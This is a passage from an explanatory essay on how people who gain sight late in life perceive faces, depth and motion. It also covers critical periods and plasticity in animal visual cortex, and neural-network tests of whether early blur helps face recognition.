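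Part of the problem could still be in the eyes. Someone with poor contrast sensitivity may not see gentle shading, and so would have had far fewer examples to learn from than her surroundings offered. But the same people also failed with occlusion, and the edge where one object hides another is often sharp and easy to see.

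## What do late-sighted people never fully recover?

The patients who could not use shading or overlap had been seeing for only a year, so they might have learned to do so later. Permanent losses are easier to identify in people who have had their sight back for a decade or more, and in people who had surgery as babies and had a whole childhood to catch up.

### Two men who regained their sight in middle age

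S.B., who had corneal grafts at 52, had been nearly blind since both his corneas became inflamed at about ten months. For *The Case of S.B.*, Gregory and Wallace (1963) searched his school and medical records to find out how much he had been able to see. In 1915 an eye surgeon noted that he could count fingers at one metre. A year later, when S.B. was ten, his acuity was 3/60 (20/400). By 1923 he could count fingers only at nine inches, and by 1957 his corneas were completely opaque.

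Gregory and Wallace concluded that S.B. had lived as a blind man all his life. His sister remembered bandages covering his eyes for most of his early childhood. He learned Braille, and his school valued his work as a boot repairer at 14 shillings a week, when a sighted worker earned 50. These facts are good evidence that his sight was of no practical use. But a boy with 20/400 acuity receives patterned images when his bandages are off, so S.B.'s brain probably had more visual input than "blind since ten months" suggests.

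After the grafts he could recognise colours and simple shapes, but according to *Plasticity of the Dorsal "Spatial" Stream in Visually Deprived Individuals*, he had great difficulty with faces, depth and everyday objects. This fits poorly with his success at naming the things in his hospital room, unless knowing what a hospital room contains helped him. He had crossed roads confidently when blind, but became nervous once he could see the traffic. He went on living much as a blind man does until he died two years after the operation.

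M.M. is a more informative case because researchers tested him with modern methods and retested him more than ten years later. When he was three and a half, a chemical explosion destroyed his left eye and scarred the cornea of his right. In 2000, surgeons restored sight to the right eye with a corneal transplant and stem cells. *Long-term deprivation affects visual perception and cortex* (Fine, Wade and colleagues, 2003) gives his age at surgery as 43. *A Lack of Experience-Dependent Plasticity After More Than a Decade* (Huber, Webster and colleagues, 2015) gives it as 46, which fits better with the same paper's figure of 43 years without patterned vision.

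The transplant gave M.M. an eye that could focus at 20/40 or better, and his retina worked normally. But because of damage in his brain, the finest stripes he could see were 1.3 pairs per degree of visual angle, compared with 30 to 40 for people with normal sight. A normal three-year-old can see at least 25 pairs per degree, so M.M. had probably seen detail about 19 times finer before his accident.

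Fine and colleagues blurred the pictures they showed to sighted controls so that everyone saw about the same amount of detail. M.M. named outlined shapes perfectly, as the controls did. He could not see shapes implied only by notches in other shapes, and he described two overlapping transparent squares as three surfaces. He named only 25% of common objects. He correctly judged whether a face was male or female 70% of the time, where guessing would give 50%, and correctly chose among happy, neutral and sad expressions 61% of the time.

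M.M. was also immune to an illusion in which two tabletops drawn in perspective have the same shape on the page but look different because we see them as receding into the distance. He matched the tabletops correctly every time, while the three controls did so only 47% to 63% of the time. The illusion probably fools only people who see depth in drawings. Newly sighted children do see the Müller-Lyer and Ponzo illusions, so illusions that look similar on paper may have different causes.

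M.M. had little trouble perceiving movement. He could tell which way patterns were drifting and recognise a walking person from a few moving dots, and within a year he could catch a large, bright ball about 80% of the time. The area of his cortex that processes motion responded normally, but the areas that usually respond to faces and objects barely responded.

Huber and colleagues tested him again in 2013, using new pictures because he had studied the old ones. His judgments of a face's sex or expression were no longer reliably better than guessing. He also could not match solid shapes seen from different angles. Brain scans still showed no area that responded more to faces than to objects. He had not clearly improved on any of the three tasks that could be compared with his earlier scores.

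These comparisons are rough, because one man answered about 40 questions per task. Within the margin of error, his object naming could have improved by as much as 28 percentage points. The new faces also had fewer of the clues he had relied on before, such as hair length and eyebrow shape, so his lower scores do not show that he had got worse.

He may also have stopped practising. He told the researchers, "I really don't challenge my vision much anymore", and said that he used sight for colour and movement but hearing and touch to read and to recognise people. He therefore got much less practice with faces in his ten years of sight than a child would in the same time.

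### How well adults can expect to see

The outcomes of S.B. and M.M. do not seem to have been unusually poor. *Visual Outcomes in Delayed Ophthalmic Procedures After Early and Prolonged Childhood Blindness* concludes from its 11 cases that about 20/200 is the best acuity an adult can reasonably expect after being nearly blind since infancy. This is 1.0 logMAR, enough to read letters about six millimetres tall from 40 centimetres away. According to the surviving reports, only half of the patients reached even 20/400, the acuity S.B. had at age ten.

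Only one patient, S.K., clearly did better. His cataracts had dissolved, so he needed just glasses, and his brain had been receiving crude images for years.

The estimate of 20/200 is rough because the cases go back to 1826 and several reports contain no measurement of acuity. Doctors are also more likely to write about remarkable patients, so typical results could be worse.

Acuity is also an incomplete measure of how useful someone's sight is. One woman in the review had a cataract removed at 23, and nine months later she still used a cane and recognised objects only by touch. After working with a specialist teacher for a year and a half, she could pick out traffic lights and mailboxes and used her sight every day.

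### Damage from a few months without vision

Decades of blindness could harm vision in many ways, so the deficits of adults like M.M. are hard to interpret. The Canadian patients, who had their cataracts removed in infancy, avoided most of these problems but still have lasting deficits.

*Critical periods re-examined* (Maurer, 2017) reports that the finest stripes a newborn can see are about 60 times coarser than the finest an adult can see, and that this acuity normally improves rapidly over the next six months. Maurer's group tested babies within ten minutes of fitting the contact lenses that gave them their first focused view. Babies up to nine months old still had the acuity of a newborn, so the usual improvement had not happened without visual input.

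Babies whose sight was restored improved measurably after just one hour of seeing, which other babies do not do in an hour. Nearly all were within the normal range by their first birthday. Maurer concludes that their nervous systems had become increasingly ready for visual input before receiving it. On this account, the prior structure includes a schedule of development that continues without visual input.

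This recovery was misleading because the patients stopped improving at about age two, while other children's acuity improved roughly fourfold between two and seven. Even two months of early deprivation could cause this shortfall. The children treated in Essen for cataracts in both eyes averaged 0.4 logMAR, or 20/50, in their better eye six years after surgery, according to *Long-Term Visual Acuity in Young Children After Lensectomy for Congenital Cataract*. Age at surgery made no significant difference in that group, but surgeons may operate soonest on the densest cataracts, which would hide the harm done by waiting.

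The loss is greater for global motion, the overall direction of a cloud of dots in which only some move together. Adults with normal sight can tell the direction when about 8% of the dots move together, but adults who missed their first months of vision need about 40%.

Poor acuity cannot explain this difference. *Better perception of global motion after monocular than after binocular deprivation* (Ellemberg, Lewis and colleagues, 2002) lists every patient's results. One eye in the congenital group with 20/30 vision needed 27% of the dots to move together, while one in the developmental group with much poorer vision, 20/200, needed only 11%. Across all the patients with cataracts in both eyes, the best result in the congenital group (19%) was worse than the worst in the developmental group (12%).

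A cataract in only one eye does much less harm to this ability. Fourteen patients born with a cataract in one eye needed about 14% on average when using that eye, although several of those eyes saw far less detail than the eyes of patients who had had cataracts in both. Maurer's explanation is that the cortical areas that combine motion signals take input from both eyes, so an eye that sees normally from birth can set up or preserve the circuits that the other eye will later use.

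### Telling faces apart

Le Grand, Mondloch and colleagues (2001), in *Early visual experience and face processing*, found a similar loss in a more specific skill. They made two sets of variations on a photograph of a face, one by moving the eyes and mouth slightly and the other by replacing them with a different person's. They showed participants one face for a fifth of a second, then another, and asked whether the two were the same.

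The 14 patients had gone without patterned vision for the first two to six months of life and had then been able to see for at least nine years. They noticed replaced features 80% of the time, compared with 79% for controls of the same age. When only the spacing between features differed, they got 62% right, compared with 81% for the controls and 50% for guessing. Neither their acuity nor the number of months they had missed predicted their scores.

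When the faces were upside down, the controls also had trouble with spacing and fell to 59%. The patients were therefore about as good with upright faces as other people are with inverted ones. They had the general ability to compare faces but lacked the special skill most people have with upright ones.

Robbins, Nishimura and colleagues (2010), in *Deficits in Sensitivity to Spacing After Early Visual Deprivation in Humans*, tested whether patients also have trouble judging spacing in things other than human faces. They moved the eyes and mouths of monkey faces by the same distances as in human faces, and moved the windows and doors of houses. Ten patients did worse than normal with human faces but about as well as other people with monkey faces and houses. If blur or unsteady eyes had caused the problem, the patients should have had trouble with the monkey faces too.

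Seven of the ten patients had done the human-face test in earlier studies, so this is only partly a new confirmation. Sighted adults are also less accurate with monkey faces (69%) than with human faces (78%), which leaves less room for a deficit to show. The house test partly addresses this second problem, because the researchers made the houses different enough that sighted adults found them about as hard as the human faces.

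Robbins and colleagues suggest that the patients' face recognition may never have specialized in human faces, as it normally does in infancy. Six-month-old babies can tell individual monkeys apart as well as individual people, but by nine months they can do it only with people unless they get practice with monkeys.

The patients went on to have nearly 50 times as much visual experience as they had missed, and it did not make up for the loss. A baby who is awake for eight hours a day would see for about 950 hours in the 118 days that the average patient missed. Nine years of seeing, at about 5,000 waking hours a year, comes to 45,000 hours.

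### Why the harm can appear years later

A sleeper effect is a permanent deficit, caused by early deprivation, in an ability that normally develops much later. *Sleeper effects* (2007) introduces the idea with three examples from cataract patients: seeing fine detail, noticing how facial features are spaced, and seeing a face as a whole rather than as parts. Newborns have none of these abilities in mature form. Early deprivation therefore removes something the later ability depends on, and the deficit doesn't show until the age when the ability would normally appear.

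| Ability | Typical development with normal sight | When dense cataracts in both eyes can harm it |
|---|---|---|
| Seeing fine detail | Very coarse at birth, adult level at about 7 | Any time up to about age 10 |
| Judging global motion | Begins at 2 to 3 months, adult level at about 12 | Only in the first months of life |
| Judging the spacing of facial features | Begins at about 5 months, adult level after age 10 | In the first months; possibly later too |

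Lewis and Maurer, in *Effects of Early Pattern Deprivation on Visual Development*, propose that, at least for simple visual abilities, those that develop earliest suffer least from abnormal input. But the age at which an ability matures does not indicate when deprivation can harm it. Acuity matures five years earlier than the perception of global motion, yet remains vulnerable for nine years longer.

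M.M. fits this timetable well. He lost his sight at three and a half, after the period when blindness can damage global motion perception but during the period when it can damage acuity. When his sight was restored, his motion perception was good but his acuity was very poor.

Sleeper effects can also make early tests misleading. A doctor who examined one of Maurer's patients at 12 months would have found normal acuity and might have declared the child fully recovered.

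### Separating a sensitive period from the effects of cataract

Developmental-cataract patients had similar surgery but had normal vision early in life, so their good results with global motion suggest that the timing of the deprivation matters. The length of the deprivation could also differ between the groups, so it helps to compare individual patients. In the study by Ellemberg and colleagues, one child lost patterned vision for five months at the age of three and later needed no more than 9% of the dots to move together. The congenital patient with the shortest deprivation lacked patterned vision for only the first three months of life, but needed at least 28%.

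In 2013, Brigitte Röder and colleagues used the same kind of control to study how the brain responds to faces. About 170 milliseconds after a picture appears, the brain produces an electrical wave that is normally larger for faces than for other things. Röder's team measured this wave in 11 people who had been born with dense cataracts and had surgery at ages from two months to 14 years. The wave was larger for faces in sighted people and in patients whose cataracts had been incomplete or had developed later. In the 11 people born with dense cataracts, it was equally large for faces, houses and scrambled pictures.

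The congenital patients' brain wave was as large for every picture as other people's is for faces. It had not become selective for faces, possibly because the brain lacked the inhibition that normally dampens responses to everything else. The patients could still tell the categories of pictures apart despite this lack of selectivity.

An earlier stage of processing seems to be spared. Sourav and colleagues found a reduced P1 wave in congenital patients, but the wave before it arrived on time, which suggests that the basic map of the visual field survived.

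Stefania Mattioni and colleagues found that much of the brain's visual organisation can survive a brief loss of visual input early in life. They scanned adults who had cataracts removed in infancy. The early visual areas responded abnormally, but the category areas of the ventral cortex distinguished different kinds of pictures much as they do in sighted people. So damage at an early stage of processing need not spread to every later stage.

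This result is hard to reconcile with the face wave unless the two methods measure different things or the length of the deprivation matters. Both explanations are plausible, because a scan can show different overall patterns of activity for faces and houses even if one fast wave is the same for both, and some of Röder's patients had been blind for years.

M.M. had normal sight for his first three years, but he still lost nearly all the category responses in his ventral cortex. The brain may need early visual input to establish these responses and later input to keep them.

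### Crossed hands

Badde and colleagues (November 2026) provide the clearest case of a deficit that only looks like a missing ability. In their touch test, each index finger receives a brief vibration, one shortly after the other, and the person says which side came first. Sighted people make more mistakes with their hands crossed, because a touch on the right hand seems to activate the right side of space, where the left hand is now.

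*How visual experience impacts the internal and external spatial mapping* measured how closely people's answers followed the true order of touches, using a slope where higher is better. When sighted people crossed their hands, the slope fell from 0.88 to 0.29. In nearly the same test, the slope for people blind from early in life fell only from 0.91 to 0.88.

Researchers had previously tested two people who gained sight after congenital cataracts, one at age two and the other at seven. Crossing the hands did not impair either of them, even after years of sight. It did impair children who had surgery in their first five months, in the usual way. These results suggested that vision at some point in the first two years permanently ties touch to visual space.

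Badde's team suspected that early vision affects only whether people make this link automatically. They tested 19 people born with dense cataracts in both eyes, who had surgery between the ages of two months and 21 years, along with 13 people who had had developmental cataracts and sighted people of matching ages. Participants wore oven mitts, and constant noise masked the buzz of the vibrators. The two touches came 45 milliseconds to 1.5 seconds apart, and most participants answered by lifting the heel on the side where they felt the first touch.

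The first experiment used only touches, so participants had no reason to think about the space around them. Crossing the hands did not reliably impair the 12 congenital patients who took part (p = 0.48). It clearly impaired the matched sighted group, and the difference between the groups was also reliable (p = 0.007). The developmental patients behaved like sighted people.

The second experiment mixed the same kind of touch pairs with pairs of sounds from two loudspeakers and pairs of one touch and one sound. Three-quarters of the trials included at least one sound, which the participants had to locate in the room. Crossing the hands now strongly impaired the 14 congenital patients, even when both stimuli were touches (p < 0.001). The patients no longer differed reliably from the sighted group.

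Badde and colleagues conclude that people who miss early vision can still use visual space to locate a touch, but don't do so automatically. They can switch between locating the touch on the body and locating it in the room, depending on the task. The connections between touch and visual space apparently develop without early vision, but early vision makes the brain use them by default.

This is also a sleeper effect. Sighted children do not show the crossed-hands problem in the touch-only test until they are about six, when the automatic link normally appears. Yet patients who had surgery as toddlers, years before that age, never acquired the link.

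The researchers suggest that the brain keeps connections it would normally prune. Young owls that wear prisms that shift their view to one side develop a second map linking sight and sound. As adults they can switch between the two maps when the prisms go on or off, and their midbrains contain extra connections. The comparison with the patients is reasonable, but nobody has looked for such connections in them.

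Only seven of the congenital patients took part in both experiments, and all seven did the touch-only experiment first. Practice is unlikely to explain the change, since it should make crossed hands less troublesome, and the other seven people in the second experiment had not done the first. The sample of 12 people is a more serious limit, because it is too small to show whether age at surgery matters. The team found no sign that it does, but if the earlier results with babies are right, patients who had surgery in their first few months should have had the usual problem.

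### Does a lasting deficit mean that innate knowledge is missing?

M.M. has had more than ten years to look at faces and still cannot reliably tell a man from a woman. His failure to learn this by looking does not show that the rest of us are born knowing it. He was born with whatever everyone else is born with, so if inborn knowledge were enough, he could do it too.

A nativist can reply that inborn knowledge fades without use, or that it needs input at a certain age to develop. Both are possible, but an empiricist who thinks babies learn the foundations of face recognition by looking at faces predicts the same failure, so the failure alone does not favour either side.

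The infant cases are more useful because they show which abilities were present at the start. Newborns already prefer to look at face-like patterns, and Maurer reports that cataract patients detect faces normally. But these patients lack sensitivity to the spacing of facial features, which no baby has until about five months. They have failed to develop a skill that everyone has to develop, rather than lost knowledge that other people are born with.

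Prior structure still matters to that skill. Maurer also reports that people who had a cataract in one eye have trouble with the spacing of facial features only if the deprivation mainly affected the right hemisphere. The left hemisphere received normal input in those patients but did not compensate. The right hemisphere therefore seems to be specially prepared to learn about faces, but it needs early visual input to do so.

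Other explanations for lasting deficits apply better to some people than to others. Poor eyesight at the time of the test explains some failures, but comparisons of acuity show that it does not explain those with global motion or spacing. Lack of practice may partly explain why M.M. did not improve, but it hardly applies to people who have seen since infancy.

Blindness can also damage visual abilities that had already developed, as it did M.M.'s acuity, and other senses may take over parts of the visual brain. *Sound suppresses earliest visual cortical processing after sight recovery* reports that sounds still alter the cortex's first visual response in patients born blind who had been seeing for almost 14 years on average. Such a takeover does not have to ruin vision, since Huber and colleagues note that M.M.'s motion area responds strongly to moving sounds, yet he perceives visual motion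 almost normally.

Another possibility is that the input these patients received later was enough to teach them the missing skills, but their brains had become less able to change. Or the input may have been too sharp for someone just learning to see, since a baby who has surgery at six months starts with sharper images than a newborn does.

For people who missed only their first few months of vision, the best explanation for their lasting deficits is that early vision either builds circuits for later use or preserves circuits that are already there. Robbins and colleagues leave both possibilities open. If early vision builds the circuits, babies learn something essential from their first blurry months of looking. If it preserves them, the essential part is inborn and only needs use. Testing adults can't distinguish the two possibilities, because the circuit is missing in both cases. Researchers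 would have to look for the circuit in newborns and, if it is there, see whether it disappears in those who cannot see.

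## What closes the window for learning to see, and can it be reopened?

By examining the brains of newborn animals, researchers can test whether early vision builds circuits or preserves existing ones. In the first visual area of the cortex, it seems mostly to preserve them. Wiesel (1981), in *The Postnatal Development of the Visual Cortex and the Influence of Environment*, reports that cells in a newborn monkey's cortex already respond best to edges at certain angles, and often respond to both eyes, before the monkey has seen any shapes. If its eyes then stay shut for many months, a considerable share of these cells respond weakly or not at all.

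In his Nobel lecture, Wiesel described two decades of work with David Hubel. They had designed their experiments partly with cataract patients in mind, because children born with cataracts often still saw badly after surgery.

### Closing one eye or both

Hubel and Wiesel sewed kittens' eyelids shut. A closed lid, like a dense cataract, lets in light but no shapes. When they closed one eye for the first three months of life and then opened it, the kitten was blind in that eye, although the eye was healthy. *Critical Periods in Vision Revisited* (Mitchell and Maurer, 2022) reports that 84% of the cells in a normal cat's first visual area respond to either eye. *Sparse Coding Can Predict Primary Visual Cortex Receptive Field Changes* reports that after an early closure, only one of the 84 cells that Hubel and Wiesel recorded responded to the closed eye.

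In a monkey's cortex, signals from the two eyes arrive in alternating bands about half a millimetre wide. When one eye was kept closed for a long time, the open eye's bands spread into the closed eye's bands, which shrank to thin strips.

Lack of use does not explain this loss, because if it did, closing both eyes would leave a cortex that responds to neither. Wiesel and Hubel report in *Extent of Recovery from the Effects of Visual Deprivation in Kittens* that after three months with both eyes closed, 73% of cells still responded, and 41% responded normally.

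They concluded that the two eyes compete for cells. When only one eye is open, it makes the cell fire, so its connections to the cell grow stronger and the closed eye's grow weaker. If both eyes are closed, neither has this advantage. This learning rule is much like the one that sharpens the brain's maps before birth.

Wiesel describes an experiment by Ray Guillery that supports this explanation. Guillery closed one eye of a kitten and destroyed a small patch of the retina in the other. In the lateral geniculate nucleus, a relay between the eyes and the cortex, cells connected to the closed eye usually stay small. But the cells that would have competed with input from the destroyed patch grew to normal size, although they had received no more visual input than their neighbours.

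Hubel and Wiesel also produced both results in a single monkey by letting it see only vertical stripes through one eye for 57 hours. Cells that preferred vertical edges came to respond mostly to the open eye, as cells do after one eye is closed. Cells that preferred horizontal edges had received no useful input from either eye, and many still responded to one eye or the other.

Good sight requires more than a cortex that responds to light, however. Wiesel and Hubel raised one kitten with both eyes closed for three months, then opened its right eye for over a year. It never learned to move around freely by sight. Fewer of its cortical cells were unresponsive than in kittens examined without a recovery period (10% versus 27%), but more responded abnormally (60% versus 32%). Wiesel and Hubel suspected that connections had re-formed in a distorted way.

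That result came from one animal, and later experiments were more encouraging. Mitchell and Maurer report that kittens raised in the dark for four months can eventually see stripes as fine as those normally raised cats can see. Vision recovers less well in kittens that had both eyes held shut, but usually better than in the deprived eye of a kitten that had only one held shut.

### Why the difference matters for late-sighted people

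Most late-sighted patients had cataracts in both eyes, so the famous experiments with one eye closed are a poor model of what happened to them. Because their eyes were at a similar disadvantage, competition between the eyes does not explain most of what they lost.

It does explain some of what happens to people with a cataract in one eye. If they later go blind in the good eye, the other eye's acuity can improve a great deal.

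In people, losing vision in both eyes does less harm than losing it in one eye to simple abilities such as acuity, especially when treatment comes late, but more harm to complex abilities such as judging the overall direction of moving dots. Mitchell and Maurer also describe a test of seeing an overall shape made by pairs of dots. Patients who had had cataracts in both eyes needed a signal 1.65 times as strong as people with normal sight did, compared with 1.26 times for those who had had a cataract in one eye.

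Mitchell and Maurer suggest that one good eye keeps sending input to the higher visual areas, which could stop hearing from taking them over. Nobody has shown that such a takeover causes the visual problems of people who had cataracts in both eyes.

### One period for each ability

Wiesel and Hubel closed one eye in monkeys of different ages to find out when the cortex is vulnerable. Before six weeks of age, a few days of closure caused a large shift towards the open eye. During the second year, it took months to cause any shift. Closing an adult's eye for a year and a half had no obvious effect.

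Repair stops being possible at an earlier age than damage does. When the researchers opened the closed eye at three weeks and closed the other, nearly all the cells switched to the newly opened eye. When they did this at one year, none of the lost function returned, even though closing an eye at that age can still do harm.

Even two properties of the same cell can have different critical periods. Nigel Daw and colleagues raised kittens with one eye open and everything they saw moving in one direction, then switched both the open eye and the direction. Most cells ended up responding to the eye that was open last but to the direction the kitten saw first, so the critical period for direction had ended before the one for eye preference.

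For cats, even the end of the best-studied period is uncertain. Hubel and Wiesel put it at about three months, but they based the upper limit on a single animal. Later experiments suggest eight months to a year, but Mitchell and Maurer point out that these estimates come from 14 animals.

### What opens the period and what ends it

The period opens when inhibitory cells called parvalbumin cells mature, rather than starting at full strength at birth. Inhibitory cells make other cells less likely to fire, mostly by releasing a chemical called GABA. Parvalbumin cells, named after a protein they contain, are fast inhibitory cells that connect to the bodies of the cortex's main excitatory cells. Gegenhuber, Sonoda and colleagues (2026), in *Astrocyte glucocorticoid receptor signalling restricts neuronal plasticity*, describe these cells as controlling when the period starts, because they make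 competition between inputs possible.

More inhibition can allow more change, probably because a cell with too little inhibition fires in response to almost anything, so its firing does little to distinguish a strong, well-timed input from a weak one. In 1998 Takao Hensch and colleagues tested mice that lacked one of the enzymes that make GABA. Closing one eye did not shift the responses of these animals' cortex towards the other eye unless the researchers gave them diazepam, a drug that strengthens the effect of GABA.

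Other changes later make the circuit harder to alter. A mesh of sugars and proteins called a perineuronal net forms around many parvalbumin cells and helps hold their connections in place. Myelin, the insulation around nerve fibres, contains molecules that discourage the fibres from growing new branches. Researchers call the nets and these molecules "molecular brakes" because removing them can restore plasticity. *Correction of amblyopia in cats and mice after the critical period* (Fong, Duffy and colleagues, 2021) lists rodent experiments in which a weak eye recovered after researchers dissolved the nets, transplanted inhibitory cells, or kept the animals in complete darkness.

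Each brake may matter more in some species than in others. In *Comparative Neuroplasticity in Frontal‐ and Lateral‐Eyed Mammals With Induced‐Binocular Vision Dysfunction*, do Amaral Júnior, Rodrigues and colleagues (2025) argue that the nets restrict plasticity less in rodents than in cats and primates. This is somewhat at odds with the evidence from rodents that recovered when researchers dissolved their nets.

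Gegenhuber and colleagues found another likely brake in astrocytes, star-shaped support cells that surround blood vessels and the connections between nerve cells. They measured which genes were active in about 71,000 visual cortex cells from mice raised in normal light or in the dark. In mice raised in the light, the stress hormone corticosterone rose around the time their eyes opened, at two weeks. The rise was smaller in mice raised in the dark.

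Corticosterone is a glucocorticoid, a hormone that acts on cells through a receptor. In astrocytes, light caused the receptor to attach to DNA at more than 6,000 places, where it helped switch on genes for maturation. Other brain cells also have the receptor, but it attached at far fewer places in them. When the researchers removed the receptor from astrocytes, the cells stayed smaller and spread fewer fine branches among the nerve cells. Gegenhuber and colleagues conclude that this signalling restricts plasticity, but say only that it may help end the critical period.

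Mitchell and Maurer report that raising kittens in total darkness delays the whole period of plasticity, while sewing both eyes shut does not, presumably because some light gets through the lids. Cataracts also let in light, so if light helps to end this period, a child with cataracts may lose plasticity on roughly the normal schedule while receiving almost no patterns to learn from. Nobody has tested this in children, and the inference combines results from cats and mice.

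### Excitation and inhibition in people who gained sight late

Researchers cannot examine parvalbumin cells in a living person, but they can estimate how much GABA a brain region contains. *Altered visual cortex excitatory/inhibitory ratio following transient congenital visual deprivation in humans* (Pant, Pitchaimuthu and colleagues, 2025) reports such estimates for 10 people born with dense cataracts in both eyes and 10 sighted people of similar ages. On average, the patients had been blind for 12 years and then able to see for 14.

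The researchers used magnetic resonance spectroscopy, which identifies chemicals by their magnetic signals, to measure GABA and a combined signal called Glx. Glx comes mainly from glutamate, the brain's main excitatory chemical, and the closely related glutamine. They divided Glx by GABA to estimate the balance of excitation to inhibition. They also recorded the brain's electrical activity and measured how steeply its strength fell from low to high frequencies, since a steeper fall may indicate more inhibition.

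The patients had a lower ratio of Glx to GABA in the visual cortex than the sighted people, and a steeper fall in electrical activity. Both results suggest relatively more inhibition, whereas small studies of people who remained blind had found signs of more excitation. Pant and colleagues suggest that blindness makes the visual cortex too excitable, and that the brain increases inhibition to compensate when sight returns. Patients with a lower ratio also tended to have better acuity, which would make sense if the extra inhibition helps.

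This explanation is speculative. The researchers scanned the patients only after surgery, so they don't know whether the ratio fell when sight returned. They also had no comparison group of people with developmental cataracts. Five of the patients had partly absorbed cataracts, and four of these had measurable acuity before surgery, between 1.0 and 1.77 logMAR. Two others had surgery in their first year.

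The scan also covered about 30 cubic centimetres of brain, and the total amount of a chemical in a block that size shows little about how strongly particular cells inhibit each other. The journal, eLife, rated the findings "valuable" but the evidence "incomplete", which seems fair. The results suggest that the cortex of people who gained sight late has a different chemical balance, but not that this balance keeps the period closed.

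### Reopening the period in animals

The most promising way to restore plasticity involves temporarily switching off an eye. One injection of tetrodotoxin, the poison in pufferfish, into the eye silences the retina for about two days by blocking the electrical signals of its nerve cells.

Mitchell, Duffy and colleagues (2016), in *Rapid recovery from the effects of early monocular deprivation*, found that silencing both retinas let animals recover quickly after losing the use of one eye early in life. Fong and colleagues then tried silencing only the stronger eye. They closed one eye in mice for three weeks, until the critical period had ended, so that the mice would not recover on their own. After a single injection of a poison that silenced the stronger eye, the cortex responded more strongly to the weaker one, and the improvement lasted after the poison wore off. Cats also improved, after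 four or five injections.

This was surprising because covering the stronger eye does not help at that age. Silencing the retina also stops the spontaneous signals that a covered retina still produces. Fong and colleagues considered whether the weaker eye had recovered only because the stronger one no longer suppressed it. They think the connections themselves recovered, because cells in the lateral geniculate nucleus that serve the weaker eye also grew back over the following weeks.

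In November 2025, Madison Echavarri-Leet and colleagues reported in *Cell Reports* that silencing the weaker eye can also work. According to MIT News' *MIT study shows how vision can be rebooted in adults with amblyopia*, they silenced it for two days in adult mice. A week later, the cortex responded about equally to both eyes, while in untreated mice it still responded more to the stronger one.

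The researchers also found a likely mechanism. When a retina goes silent, cells in the lateral geniculate nucleus, part of the thalamus, start to fire together in bursts. Similar bursts help to wire the visual system before birth. The bursts depend on a type of pore that lets calcium into the cell, called a calcium channel. In mice bred without these channels, silencing the stronger eye no longer helped the weaker one. The treatment may therefore work by briefly returning the adult brain to an earlier pattern of activity.

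The main result of the 2025 experiment was a ratio of electrical responses in the cortex, which does not measure how well a mouse can see. The treatment may also have side effects. De Paola, Jones and colleagues (2026) found in *Loss and recovery of neurofilament in the cat lateral geniculate nucleus* that silencing one retina in cats reduced levels of neurofilament, a protein that stabilises the inner skeleton of nerve cells, although the levels later recovered. They note that researchers still know little about how the treatment affects cells in the visual pathway.

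### What has worked in people

As of late 2025, the MIT researchers had not yet shown that silencing the weaker eye works in other species or in people. Doctors have no widely accepted treatment for amblyopia after age 12, according to *State-Dependent Brain Stimulation for Visual Neurorehabilitation*. The same review describes an experiment in which magnetic pulses to the visual cortex improved contrast sensitivity in all six amblyopic adults who received them at ten pulses a second. The experimenters followed the effect for only half an hour.

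Some evidence suggests that plasticity can last into adulthood. *Human deprivation amblyopia* cites case reports of people who lost or damaged their good eye after the critical period and whose weak eye then improved. These people resemble Fong's mice, except that their stronger eye never recovered.

None of this would obviously help someone who had cataracts in both eyes, because they have no dominant eye to silence. All the animals treated in the tetrodotoxin experiments had lost vision in only one eye.

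Training may be more useful to these patients. In 2012 Seong Taek Jeon, Terri Lewis and Daphne Maurer asked a small group of adults who had been born with cataracts in both eyes to play an action video game for 40 hours over a month. Most improved at several visual tasks, including seeing fine detail and judging the direction of moving dots. They had been able to see since childhood, so they could still improve after decades of ordinary visual experience. Mitchell and Maurer now list the age limit for this kind of recovery as "Unlimited?"

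### Why a late failure does not measure the data a task needs

Fong's treated and untreated mice had similar visual experience, but only the treated mice recovered. So the untreated mice had enough visual input to recover, but their brains did not use it. Someone who studied only the untreated mice might conclude that the task needs far more data, or that no amount would be enough.

We could make the same mistake with late-sighted people, whose brains may have stopped changing in the way a particular skill requires. Even so, releasing the brakes might not teach M.M. to recognise faces. Nearly all the research on mechanisms concerns which eye a cell responds to, and the areas that process faces and objects may follow different rules.

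Plasticity doesn't disappear all at once, since late-sighted children can still improve their contrast sensitivity and their memory for pictures. But we can't use M.M.'s ten years of looking at faces to estimate how many faces a person with normal plasticity would need to see before they could tell men from women.

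## Does the order in which visual input arrives matter?

People who gain sight late have less adaptable brains than babies, but they start with better visual input. The retina's cone cells, which provide colour and fine detail, are immature at birth, so a newborn sees a blurred and nearly colourless world that becomes sharper and more colourful over the first years of life. A ten-year-old who has just had cataract surgery already has mature cones. Her colour vision is normal within days, and her eyes can send her brain more detail than a newborn's can.

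Pawan Sinha, who founded Project Prakash, and his colleagues think that newborns benefit from their poor eyesight, an idea they call the "adaptive initial degradation" hypothesis. A baby who can't make out details has to recognise things by their overall shape, and one who can't see colour has to rely on patterns of light and dark. The baby keeps these habits when her eyesight improves. A child who sees detail and colour from her first day of sight can rely on those instead, and may never learn to recognise things without them.

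If this explanation is right, some deficits usually blamed on a critical period have a different cause. The late-sighted child's brain might still be able to learn the missing skill, but the first images she saw did not require it to.

### Starting with blur

Researchers can't give healthy newborns adult visual acuity to test its effects, so most of the evidence comes from artificial neural networks. In *Potential downside of high initial visual acuity* (2018), Vogelsang, Gilad-Gutnick and colleagues used one to try to explain why children treated for congenital cataracts have trouble telling faces apart.

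The network, a variant of AlexNet, learned to identify people from photographs of their faces. Katzhendler and Weinshall, who repeated the experiment in *Blurred Images Lead to Bad Local Minima* (2019), describe training schedules of 500 epochs, or passes through all the training pictures. One network trained on blurred faces for 250 epochs and then on clear ones for 250, to imitate normal development. Another trained on clear faces throughout, to imitate a cataract patient. Others trained on clear faces first and blurred ones afterwards, or only on blurred ones. The blur was so strong that people could hardly tell the faces apart.

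Each detector in the network's first layer covers a small patch of the picture. After training on blurred faces, the detectors responded to broader patterns within their patches, and they kept doing so when the pictures became clear. According to the National Eye Institute's *NIH-funded study proposes blurry vision in babies may guide brain development* (2018), even a fairly short period of blur caused this. The network trained on blurred faces first performed best overall, the one trained on clear faces first did worse, and the one trained only on clear faces did worst. Broad detectors might help with faces because judging the distance between the eyes and the mouth requires comparing parts that are far apart.

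Katzhendler and Weinshall got similar results but drew the opposite conclusion. On clear faces, the network trained on blurred faces and then clear ones was less accurate than the network trained only on clear faces. It scored higher only when they combined its scores on clear faces with its scores on blurred ones, which the other network had never been trained on. They then trained a network on clear and blurred faces in random order, and it was more accurate than the blur-first network at every level of blur. So the original experiment mostly showed that training on blurred images helps a network recognize them.

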